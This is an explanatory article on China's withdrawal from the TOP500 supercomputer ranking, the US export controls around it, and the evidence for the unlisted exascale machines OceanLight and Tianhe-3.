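# China's withdrawal from the TOP500 and its unlisted exascale supercomputers

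## When did Chinese centres stop submitting machines to the TOP500, and why?

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers whose operators submit a result. Its organisers have published it every June and November since 1993. Chinese machines held first place for much of the 2010s, but China's national supercomputing centres then stopped submitting results for their newest systems. Research papers and leaks have since pointed to at least two unlisted Chinese exascale machines, meaning machines that can perform at least a billion billion (10^18) operations a second in the 64-bit arithmetic usual in science. These are OceanLight, the successor to the former list leader Sunway TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, designed at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha.

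LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, returned China to first place when it entered the list in June 2026, and it was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain off the list.

### How a machine gets onto the list

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Jack Dongarra explained that an operator runs a benchmark and submits the result through the list's website. Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced the benchmark and co-founded the list. However fast a machine is, it does not appear unless its operator submits a result. Chinese centres are not the only operators that leave machines out, since most of the big American cloud companies do not submit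 their AI systems.

The benchmark, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), times how long a machine takes to solve a huge dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, with every number stored in 64 bits (FP64). The solution takes about two-thirds of n³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the machine's speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run, or roughly 3.6 × 10^22 operations. At the recorded speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 operations a second), the run took about four and a half hours. The matrix alone fills about 11 of the 13 petabytes of memory that the report lists for the whole system.

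Each entry lists two speeds. Peak performance (Rpeak) is the number of nodes, the separate computers networked into one machine, multiplied by the speed each could reach in theory. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with a theoretical speed of 120.6 teraflop/s (trillions of operations a second) each, for a peak of about 2.7 exaflop/s. Sustained performance (Rmax) is the speed measured on the HPL run, and it decides the ranking. LineShine sustained about 80 percent of its peak. TaihuLight had sustained 74 percent, or 93 of 125.4 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s).

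An operator that submits a machine also reveals a fair amount about its hardware. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine's site and builder, its 13,789,440 cores, the type and clock speed of its processor, its network and its operating system. An outsider can use such details to check whether the claimed peak is consistent with them. But Dongarra's report on LineShine gives neither the chip's manufacturer nor its fabrication process, and the machine still took first place.

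### China's record, and three different endings

China first led the list in 2010, with Tianhe-1A, which held first place for one edition. Tianhe-2 led six editions from 2013 to 2015, and TaihuLight led four in 2016 and 2017. These add up to the eleven of twenty lists that VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) credits to China for 2010 to 2019. By 2017 China had 202 systems on the list and the United States had 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* retells an interview in which Dongarra recalled that Chinese institutions and companies were keen to take part in those years and prized a place in the top ten.

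Accounts of when Chinese centres stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 differ by as much as seven years. Supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) dates China's abstention from 2016. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates it from 2017, and Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026) likewise calls LineShine, which debuted at that conference, the first Chinese submission in nine years. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that China submitted machines until 2023. Most of the disagreement arises because these writers are dating different things.

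China last held first place in 2017, with TaihuLight. It lost the position because an American machine overtook TaihuLight in 2018, not because China withdrew. TaihuLight stayed on the list and was in sixth place by mid-2022.

The national centres' withdrawal is best dated to 2021, when finished Chinese flagships were first missing from the list after OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had reportedly run HPL. A national centre last entered a wholly new flagship, TaihuLight, in 2016, though the Guangzhou centre submitted an upgraded Tianhe-2, renamed Tianhe-2A, in 2018. The lack of new flagships in the years after TaihuLight does not prove that any centre was withholding one, because machines of this size are built years apart and the successors existed only as prototypes in 2018. Some accounts date the withdrawal from the South China Morning Post's reports of a halt, but those came in 2022.

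Companies and universities kept submitting smaller machines for longer. On the June 2022 list, China still had more systems than any other country, 173 against 126 for the United States. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the South China Morning Post that some Chinese universities were still submitting data. Cozma's nine years therefore cannot be right for submissions in general, and 2023 is a reasonable date for when these smaller entries stopped too. It is the least certain of the dates, because Reuters does not identify the last machine entered.

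Some accounts of the withdrawal also mention 2019, such as Asia Financial's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The United States imposed a round of sanctions that year, but nothing in particular changed on the list.

### What the United States did

Between 2015 and 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the Chinese centres' access to American technology in four steps. The first three used the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes each addition to the list, with its reasons, in the Federal Register.

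In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), listed NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American multicore chips, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and the Bureau believed both machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2 was then first on the TOP500. Officials would review licence applications case by case, so exports were still possible in principle, but NUDT could not upgrade Tianhe-2 with Intel's Xeon Phi processors as planned and turned to an accelerator of its own design.

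In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security added five more Chinese organisations to the Entity List through *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). They were the computer maker Sugon, its chip affiliate Higon, two Chengdu firms in which Higon had a stake (Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit and Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology), and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The Bureau wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users and that a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff owned the Jiangnan institute. It also described Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three entities leading China's development of exascale computing. This time, licence applications would face a presumption of denial. Chinese state television immediately connected the new names with ranked machines. CGTN's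 *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) identified the Jiangnan institute as the designer of TaihuLight's core chips and Sugon as the maker of the world's 43rd fastest computer.

The third round took effect on 8 April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers four more national centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers: the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, Sunway Microelectronics and Tianjin Phytium Information Technology. The Bureau said all seven had bought American goods for activities that supported China's military actors, its "destabilizing" military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Licence applications again faced a presumption of denial. Wuxi is home to TaihuLight and OceanLight, and Phytium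 designs the processors reportedly used in Tianhe-3. The Shenzhen centre's entry includes the alias Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, the name of LineShine's builder.

The fourth step went beyond named organisations. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) legally defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Anyone who knows that a controlled item is going into such a machine in China needs a licence and can normally expect a refusal. The rule also covers many goods made outside the United States with American technology or software, and tightened the restriction on such goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the seven national centres named since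 2015.

The threshold is based on peak speed, so leaving a machine off the TOP500 does not exempt it from the rule. But the control depends on what the exporter knows, and a published entry would make it hard for the exporter to claim ignorance.

### Why the centres went quiet

The usual explanation, which insideHPC calls the consensus theory, is that the centres feared more sanctions. Much of the testimony for this is anonymous or second-hand.

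A scientist in China told the South China Morning Post, for its 2022 article *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The scientist spoke anonymously and without permission, but this is the most direct statement from inside China in those years. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises supercomputing research, did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

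Dongarra speaks on the record, and he knows first-hand that the list has received no submissions for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, but his explanations are second-hand or speculative. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that, after a visit to Beijing, he speculated that having the world's top machine might lead Washington to restrict technology further. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit. This stronger claim is hearsay, though Dongarra knows the people concerned, and it suggests that someone above the centres forbade submissions, rather than that the centres held back out of fear. *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the state-run Global Times, blames American measures for the secrecy.

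In 2026, James Lin, vice director of the high-performance computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a conference audience in Hamburg a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with Chinese names on the Entity List. Lockwood, who was there, called the ranking a "hitlist" and wrote that any Chinese centre that appeared on it lost the right to buy American processors.

This goes further than the American texts do. The Bureau's stated reasons for the listings never cite a place in the ranking; they cite military customers, weapons work and purchases of American parts. In 2019 the Bureau already knew who was leading China's exascale projects, although no exascale machine had appeared on any TOP500 list. But the 2015 notice does name two machines that had ranked first, and a centre director in Wuxi could reasonably have concluded that a high ranking invites sanctions. The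 machines that rank first are also the ones a defence ministry would want, so the overlap on Lin's slide cannot show whether the Bureau was responding to their rank or their military value. There is good evidence that Chinese scientists feared sanctions, but it is doubtful that silence protected them, since the April 2021 listings still included the centre and the chip designers behind the new machines.

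A narrower version of the same idea is that the centres were protecting their suppliers. Once the centres were on the Entity List, they had less to lose themselves, but the companies that made their chips and components might still have been at risk. LineShine gives this some support, because its designers have kept the chip's manufacturer secret while seeking publicity for everything else. But LineShine also shows that an operator can take first place without identifying the factory, so the need to hide a factory does not by itself explain staying off the list. No witness, named or unnamed, has given this as the reason the centres did not submit their machines in 2021.

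Another theory is that China did not want to take first place and soon lose it. It comes from The Next Platform (2021), the trade publication that broke the story of the two machines. Citing an anonymous source based in the United States, it reported that OceanLight had sustained 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL in March 2021, and noted that Frontier, an American machine then under construction at Oak Ridge, would probably sustain about 1.3. That November it added that people close to the results suspected the centres did not want to lead so briefly. Frontier was late and entered the list only in June 2022, so a submission in spring 2021 would have led for two editions in a row, though the Chinese could not have known that. The theory fits badly with their earlier behaviour, since Tianhe-1A led for a single edition, and it does not explain why the machines stayed off the list after Frontier had arrived,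 when second place was available.

The teams behind OceanLight published papers about their work on it and competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding scientific computing on large machines. They would not have done that if they wanted to hide the machine, so general secrecy is at most a partial explanation for the missing submissions. They did withhold the standard benchmark result and the full specification that goes with it. China's own ranking of its 100 fastest systems also leaves out the exascale machines, so the objection was not to the TOP500 as a foreign institution.

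The timing suggests but does not establish that the April 2021 additions to the Entity List led Chinese centres to stop submitting. The reported HPL runs took place in March 2021, the month before the additions. The Next Platform first heard of the results that April, off the record, from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that so much engineering would go without international recognition. It inferred from this one conversation that the decision "was made early, if not in advance", but it does not give the exact date, so the contact may have spoken before or after the listings. If the decision came before the April measures, those of 2015 and 2019 could still have caused it. The designers of both machines were on the Entity List by mid-2019.

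It is also unclear who decided. Zhou doubted in 2022 that there was an order from the top, since universities were still submitting, but Dongarra's colleagues spoke of not having permission. In 2026, LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and therefore felt free to submit it, according to the New York Times story that World Trade Scanner reprinted as *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. A ban that covered only state-funded machines could reconcile these accounts, and would explain why the flagships are missing, why universities and companies kept submitting after 2021, and why LineShine was submitted. Nobody has produced such a rule, and Lockwood heard at the conference that the designers had to fight officials for permission to submit, which they should not have needed if only funding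 mattered.

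## How do outsiders know that OceanLight is an exascale machine?

OceanLight has no entry on the TOP500, so outsiders have had to work out its speed from other evidence. Some of it comes from a leak that The Next Platform published in October 2021. The anonymous source said the machine had sustained 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL that March, and gave its peak as 1.3 exaflop/s and its power draw as 35 megawatts. The rest comes from papers and slides that scientists have published under their own names about programs they ran on the machine.

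The leaked figures would make OceanLight exascale in both peak and sustained speed. But The Next Platform gave no problem size, running time or number of nodes, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures as they can for LineShine. The signed papers allow a check of at least the peak speed.

### Working out the peak from the chip

OceanLight's processor is the SW26010-Pro. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, a Chinese state research centre designed it and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactured it. *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, a physics paper from August 2021, described the chip's layout before the leak. The chip has 390 cores in six groups, each with one managing core and 64 compute cores in an eight-by-eight grid. Each node has one chip and 96 gigabytes of memory.

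Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used 107,520 nodes for the work in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize. At 390 cores per node, that is 41,932,800 cores, exactly the number they report.

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives each chip a theoretical peak of 13.824 teraflop/s in FP64, which follows from the chip's design. Each compute core works on 512 bits at a time, or eight FP64 numbers. If it multiplies and adds all eight in every clock cycle, it performs 16 operations per cycle, so 384 compute cores running at 2.25 gigahertz perform 13.824 trillion operations a second. The Next Platform gives 14.03 teraflop/s, which is about what the chip would reach if its six managing cores were also counted. With either figure, 107,520 chips have a combined peak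 of about 1.5 exaflop/s.

The same method gives the right answer for TaihuLight, whose official peak is 125.4 petaflop/s. It has 40,960 chips, according to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020), and at 3.06 teraflop/s each, they total 125.3 petaflop/s.

Other teams give slightly different sizes for OceanLight. Zhu, Luo and colleagues used 108,960 nodes for *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021), while Guo and colleagues describe a machine with 102,400. These counts put the peak between 1.42 and 1.53 exaflop/s. Even the smaller machine would have to lose almost 30 percent of its nodes for its peak to fall below one exaflop/s.

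The papers are not fully independent of one another, because the chip's rating presumably comes from its designers in every case. But their authors work at many institutions, including some in Japan, Britain and the United States, and the sizes and speeds they have reported over four years are consistent. Tom's Hardware reported that the chip's makers also exhibited actual processors at SC23, the 2023 meeting of the main American supercomputing conference.

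The Next Platform has speculated that OceanLight might be even larger, with 163,840 nodes and a peak of almost 2.3 exaflop/s, but it called this a hunch. The largest published runs used about 109,000 nodes.

The derived peak of 1.5 exaflop/s is higher than the leaked one. OceanLight's reported 1.05 exaflop/s is 70 percent of the derived peak and 81 percent of the leaked peak. The 70 percent figure is more plausible because TaihuLight, which uses an older chip from the same family, sustained 74 percent of its peak on HPL. At that efficiency, OceanLight would reach about 1.1 exaflop/s with the derived peak.

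A peak of 1.3 exaflop/s corresponds to about 93,000 nodes. The March run may have used only part of the machine, the chips may have run at a lower clock speed, or the source may have got the number wrong. Multiplying out the chip's specifications would have given 1.5 exaflop/s, which suggests that the source did not invent the figures that way.

The 35-megawatt power figure is harder to check. It works out to about 325 watts for each of the 107,520 nodes, which is plausible for one large chip with its memory and its share of the network. It also implies 30 billion operations a second per watt, well short of the 52.59 billion that TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) gives for Frontier.

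### The quantum simulation that won the Gordon Bell Prize

Liu and colleagues used OceanLight to simulate a quantum computer running a random quantum circuit. The circuit applies a random sequence of operations, called gates, in layers to qubits, which store the computer's information. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of zeros and ones, and some strings are more likely than others. Each possible string has an amplitude, a number whose squared magnitude is the string's probability.

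The obvious way to simulate a circuit is to store every amplitude and update them all after each gate. A circuit with n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each possible string. For 53 qubits they would fill roughly 70 petabytes, about seven times OceanLight's memory, and for 100 qubits no computer could hold them.

The team therefore treated the circuit as a tensor network. Each gate becomes a tensor, a small array of numbers, and two tensors share an index wherever a qubit passes from one gate to the next. To contract two tensors, the program multiplies their matching entries and sums over the shared index, which merges them into one. Contracting the whole network leaves a single number, the amplitude of one chosen string. The sequence of contractions can change the amount of work by orders of magnitude, and a poor sequence produces intermediate tensors too big for memory. To keep them small,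 the team fixed the values of some indices, contracted the reduced network separately for every combination of those values, and added up the results.

Their largest circuit, labelled 10×10×(1+40+1), had 100 qubits in a ten-by-ten grid and 40 layers of gates between an opening and a closing layer. They split the calculation of an amplitude into 32⁶ pieces, or just over a billion, by fixing six indices with 32 possible values each. Two core groups of a chip worked on each piece and needed no results from other nodes until the final sum. Most of the work in a piece was dense matrix multiplication, which keeps the cores busy with little traffic to memory.

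As a result, the program ran unusually close to the hardware's limit. It sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32, 80 percent of the 1.5 exaflop/s peak that the team gives for the machine. With a mixture of FP32 and FP16, it sustained 4.4 exaflop/s out of a peak of 5.9. The team timed three runs and counted the arithmetic instructions that the calculation needed. The processors' counters recorded 10 to 20 percent more operations, but the team used the lower count.

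The same paper also reports that OceanLight took 304 seconds to simulate a sampling task that Google had run on Sycamore, its 53-qubit quantum processor. In 2019 Google reported that Sycamore had drawn a million samples from a random circuit in 200 seconds, and estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500, would need 10,000 years. IBM researchers soon answered that Summit could do it in about two and a half days by using its disks as extra memory, though they did not run the simulation.

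The time taken to simulate Sycamore is much weaker evidence of the machine's speed than the 100-qubit run. The simulation contracted very large tensors with very small ones, so the cores spent most of their time waiting for data. The program reached 60.4 petaflop/s in FP32, 4 percent of the peak.

The 304-second run also did less than Google's full task. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which shares many authors with the prize-winning paper, puts the hardest Sycamore sampling task at about a week. In the 304-second run, the team fixed 32 of the 53 qubits and computed the amplitudes of all the strings that agree on those 32, about two million, whereas Sycamore's samples are not restricted in this way. Most of the contraction is common to all such strings, so computing two million amplitudes takes little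 more computation than computing one.

Sycamore's samples, however, are very noisy. Google estimated their fidelity at 0.2 percent, so a million of them are equivalent to about 2,000 perfect ones. For a fair comparison, a supercomputer therefore needs to produce only 2,000 perfect and independent samples. OceanLight produced one in 276 seconds, and the week is extrapolated from that one sample, since 2,000 times 276 seconds is 6.4 days.

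The prize-winning team made a similar calculation in an appendix, multiplying 304 seconds by 2,000 to get seven days, but their abstract compares the 304 seconds directly with the 10,000 years. A week is still a tiny fraction of Google's estimate, but the improvement came largely from better algorithms, and OceanLight's peak is only a few times Summit's.

### AI training and two other benchmarks

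A group from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions used OceanLight for a large AI training project called BaGuaLu. The Next Platform reported that the project ran on 96,000 nodes, which at 390 cores each is 37.44 million cores. The model in that run had 14.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The group also projected that its system could scale to 174 trillion parameters, but it had not trained a model of that size.

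OceanLight has enough memory to hold the model's parameters, although The Next Platform could not see how so large a model would fit. The 174 trillion parameters take up about 0.7 petabytes in FP32, and 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes in total. Training also requires storing several more numbers per parameter, and training a model to a useful standard takes much more than fitting it into memory. The run mainly confirms OceanLight's size.

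Zhu and colleagues ran a standard benchmark, HPCG, on 108,960 nodes and presented the result at a conference in November 2021. HPCG solves a system of equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero. It does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, so the score depends mostly on memory speed.

OceanLight reached 5.91 petaflop/s on the HPCG benchmark, about 0.4 percent of its peak. That would still have placed it third on the June 2023 list in TOP500's *HPCG* (2023), behind Japan's Fugaku (16.0) and Frontier (14.05) and ahead of Finland's LUMI (3.40). The slides give no HPL score for OceanLight, although one of them compares the HPL and HPCG scores of the ten fastest listed machines.

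Two years later, *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reported a result from about 40 million cores on HPL-MxP, a lower-precision variant of HPL. The program factorises the matrix, which is most of the work, in lower precision, and then improves the rough solution by iterative refinement (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). The final answer is as accurate as HPL's, but most of the arithmetic can run at FP16 speed.

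The score of 5 exaflop/s fits the machine that the other papers describe. The chip is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, with 55.3 teraflop/s in FP16 by The Next Platform's own account, so forty million cores have an FP16 peak of about 5.7 exaflop/s. The Next Platform inferred from the score that OceanLight might have an FP64 peak of 2.5 exaflop/s, but this assumes that the chip is only twice as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

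OceanLight's HPL score cannot be calculated from this result. *HPL MxP*, a page on Lockwood's website, notes that the benchmark cannot distinguish a machine that is fast in FP64 from one that is just much faster in low precision. LineShine's HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflop/s, which Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, is 3.6 times its HPL score. For Aurora, an American machine, the ratio is about 11.5. Those ratios would put OceanLight's HPL score anywhere between 0.43 and 1.39 exaflop/s.

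### The argument over precision

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*, from November 2021, makes the best-known case against the leaked HPL score. Many processors handle FP32 numbers about twice as fast as FP64 numbers, which take up twice as much space. The article questioned how a machine that had supposedly sustained 1.05 exaflop/s in FP64 could reach only 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32. It concluded that this inconsistency cast doubt on the leaked results for both OceanLight and Tianhe-3. It also likened the reduced precision of the quantum simulation to cheating on a benchmark.

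The charge of cheating is unfair, because Liu and colleagues state the precision next to each speed in their abstract and the Gordon Bell Prize does not require FP64 arithmetic. American teams had also reported mixed-precision speeds, including 2.3 exaflop/s for a genetics program on Summit.

A reader commented under the article that real applications run much further below peak than HPL does, and OceanLight's published results mostly support this. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (Fu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the turbine simulation in the table, which ran on about 60 percent of the machine. The FP64 shares are based on an assumed 14 teraflop/s per node.

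| Program | Source | Precision | Sustained speed (petaflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-qubit circuit | Liu and colleagues | FP32 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Sycamore circuit | Liu and colleagues | FP32 | 60.4 | 4% |
| Rocket-fuel flame | Guo and colleagues | FP32 | 439 | 32% |
| Gas turbine blades | Fu and colleagues | FP64 | 115.8 | 14% |
| HPCG | Zhu and colleagues | FP64 | 5.91 | 0.4% |
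| HPL | anonymous | FP64 | 1,050 | 70% |

But the reply does not fit the disputed run. If the prize-winning team's FP32 peak of 1.5 exaflop/s is correct, their program used a larger share of peak than HPL did. A better answer is that this chip is no faster in FP32 than in FP64. The Next Platform gives 14.03 teraflop/s for both, and *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) also gives 14 for FP32. With equal rates, 1.05 exaflop/s in FP64 and 1.2 in FP32 are compatible, because the quantum simulation needs far less communication between nodes than HPL.

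The hardware website Chips and Cheese gives a different FP32 rate in its account of the chip's presentation at SC23: 27.6 teraflop/s, twice the FP64 rate. Measurements suggest that the two rates are equal. If FP32 ran at 27.6 teraflop/s, a program limited by arithmetic could at most double its speed by switching to FP16, but the 100-qubit simulation became 3.7 times as fast. When Guo and colleagues made the same switch in a neural network's matrix multiplications, they sped up by a factor of 4.24 on OceanLight but only 2.13 on Fugaku.

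The objection in Tom's Hardware fails even if the higher rate is correct. The machine would then have an FP32 peak of about 3 exaflop/s, and 1.2 exaflop/s would be 40 percent of that peak, which is ordinary for an application.

None of this confirms the leaked HPL score. The signed papers establish that OceanLight has more than 100,000 nodes and an FP64 peak of 1.4 to 1.5 exaflop/s, but they report sustained speeds above one exaflop/s only in lower precision. Their fastest FP64 run is the turbine simulation, at 115.8 petaflop/s. To pass one exaflop/s on HPL, OceanLight would need to sustain between 66 and 71 percent of its peak, a smaller share than TaihuLight sustained, so the leaked score is probably about right. However, the only direct evidence for the score is the anonymous source, and in November 2023 TOP500 still described Frontier as the only system with a reported HPL result above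 one exaflop/s.

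## What is known about Tianhe-3 and the planned third machine?

There is less evidence about Tianhe-3 than about OceanLight, and it is less consistent. Published figures for its peak speed range from 1.3 to 2.05 exaflop/s. Reports also differ on which processor it uses, which city it is in and whether it is the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou centre unveiled in December 2023.

### Four figures for the peak

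The anonymous source who described OceanLight to The Next Platform in October 2021 also said that Tianhe-3 had run HPL that March. The source gave a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s but no exact sustained speed, only "enough sustained to be functional exascale".

David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave higher figures a few weeks later in a talk at the SC21 supercomputing conference. According to DatacenterDynamics, he put the peak at 1.7 exaflop/s and the HPL result at 1.3, and had heard the result from someone else two days earlier. The article says the earlier figures were lower because they described an incomplete system, which the builders only finished at the end of October. But Kahaner called this the "first Linpack run", which seems inconsistent with a run in March unless he meant the first on the complete machine. Somebody may also have confused peak and sustained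 speed, since 1.3 is the peak in one account and the sustained speed in the other.

The Next Platform later reported a rumour of a still faster machine. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the only figures from people who have used Tianhe-3. It describes a system of more than 110,000 nodes.

| Date | Source | Basis | Peak (exaflop/s) | Sustained on HPL (exaflop/s) |
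|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | The Next Platform | anonymous source | 1.3 | no exact figure |
| November 2021 | Kahaner, in DatacenterDynamics | second-hand | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| November 2023 | The Next Platform | rumour | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| April 2026 | Han and colleagues | users of the machine | 1.6 | none |

### The MT-3000 processor

Both 2021 accounts describe nodes with two kinds of chip: a general-purpose Arm processor from Phytium, the FT-2000+, and a separate accelerator, the Matrix-2000+. An early Tianhe-3 prototype used this design. Han and colleagues instead describe nodes built around the MT-3000, or Matrix-3000, a single chip that does both jobs. The Next Platform quotes an abstract in which the chip's designers say that NUDT designed all of it. Phytium's role in the finished machine is therefore doubtful.

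The MT-3000 has 16 general-purpose cores, which run Linux and manage four acceleration clusters. Each cluster has 24 control cores, and each control core directs 16 accelerator cores, so the chip has 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores in total. The clusters have no operating system. *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (2022) describes software developed to make them usable: hthreads, an interface that spares programmers from handling the hardware directly, and a version of OpenCL, a standard language for programming accelerators.

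The chip's main weakness is its memory bandwidth. Lu, Luan and colleagues, who adapted language models to the MT-3000, put its actual bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes a second in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026). Nvidia's V100, an older graphics processor with a lower FP64 speed, has 900. To run at full speed, the MT-3000 has to perform almost 100 operations on every byte it fetches. HPL can do that because it reuses each number many times, but many scientific programs cannot.

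### Checking the peak against the node count

Han and colleagues report up to 11.5 teraflop/s for the MT-3000, and its designers report 11.6 in FP64. The Next Platform argues that 11.6 is a single chip's speed on the HPL benchmark and that the chip's peak is about 12.87.

The chip's layout suggests a peak of 11.6 teraflop/s. According to Lu and colleagues, each accelerator core has three multiply-add units, which together perform six operations per cycle. At 1.2 gigahertz, 1,536 such cores reach 11.06 teraflop/s, and the control and general-purpose cores could plausibly supply the remaining half a teraflop/s. The designers also built a prototype with 1,024 of these chips and gave its peak as nearly 12 petaflop/s, or about 11.6 teraflop/s per chip.

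At 11.5 teraflop/s each, 110,000 nodes have a combined peak of 1.27 exaflop/s, well below the 1.6 exaflop/s that Han and colleagues give. Reaching 1.6 exaflop/s would take about 139,000 nodes, or 124,000 at The Next Platform's higher chip speed. "More than 110,000" does not strictly exclude 139,000, but it would be a strange way to describe that number. Han and colleagues' figures for OceanLight, 107,520 nodes and 1.5 exaflop/s, are consistent with each other.

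The builders may have added nodes since the paper's count, or the production chips may run faster than the prototype's. With 110,000 nodes, a clock speed of about 1.5 gigahertz would give 1.6 exaflop/s. The 1.6 figure may also be wrong. The node count best fits the lowest of the four figures, since 1.3 exaflop/s corresponds to about 113,000 nodes. Kahaner's 1.7 would require 148,000 nodes, and the rumoured 2.05 about 178,000. The Next Platform outlined a machine with 160,000 chips, but it based the design on the rumoured figure, so the design is not independent evidence for that figure.

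Tianhe-3's peak is above one exaflop/s on any of these figures, but its sustained speed is less certain. The 1,024-node prototype sustained 80 to 82 percent of its peak on HPL, and its developers projected about 75 percent for a system of 100 cabinets. At 75 percent, a peak of 1.27 exaflop/s would mean a sustained speed of 0.95, just under exascale, while a peak of 1.6 would mean 1.2.

The leaks did not include a power figure for Tianhe-3, but the designers put the chip's efficiency at 45.4 billion operations a second per watt, which implies roughly 256 watts per chip. The machine would then draw about 28 megawatts with 110,000 chips or 36 megawatts with 139,000, not counting the network and cooling.

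### What scientists have run on it

Han and colleagues used Tianhe-3 to simulate how radiation and heat age the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. In the usual method, atomistic kinetic Monte Carlo, atoms jump one at a time into gaps in the crystal. At each step, the program calculates the rate of every possible jump, picks one with probability proportional to its rate, and advances the simulated time. A larger piece of steel has more possible jumps, so each step covers less time. The team estimates that a leading supercomputer would need about 30 years to simulate one year of a vessel's life this way.

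They therefore trained one neural network to choose jumps that change the material over the long run, rather than jumps that the next one undoes, and a second to estimate how much time has passed. They also split the vessel into small boxes that could be simulated independently. On Tianhe-3, each box held 844 billion atoms in about ten cubic micrometres of steel. For a total of 409,600 boxes, 8,192 nodes ran the simulation 29.4 times as fast as 256 nodes, which is 92 percent of the ideal 32-fold gain. When the team instead kept the workload at 50 boxes per node, however many nodes they used, the efficiency was 93 percent.

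The largest run used eight times as many nodes as the MT-3000 prototype had, so a much bigger machine exists. But its 8,192 nodes are only about 7 percent of 110,000, whereas several teams have used almost all of OceanLight. The high efficiency also provides little information about Tianhe-3's network, because the boxes exchange no data. The only arithmetic speed in the paper, 80 petaflop/s, comes from a different Chinese machine, ORISE.

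### Tianjin or Guangzhou?

Much of the confusion about Tianhe-3's location dates from the launch of Tianhe Xingyi at the Guangzhou centre. Ma's Xinhua report, *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统* (2023), says the new system multiplied Tianhe-2's general-purpose CPU power, network capacity and storage. Tencent News' *(Bilingual)远超“天河二号”!新一代国产超算系统“天河星逸”在广州发布* (2023) adds that it uses Chinese multi-core processors. Neither report mentions exascale performance or the MT-3000.

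Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Exaflop-class supercomputer* nevertheless found that Xingyi matched the general description of Tianhe-3. In February 2024, The Next Platform treated the two as one machine and concluded that it had been wrong to place Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. *Tianhe-3*, a page on Lockwood's website, also describes a single machine in Guangzhou, but it cites The Next Platform's article and so is not independent support.

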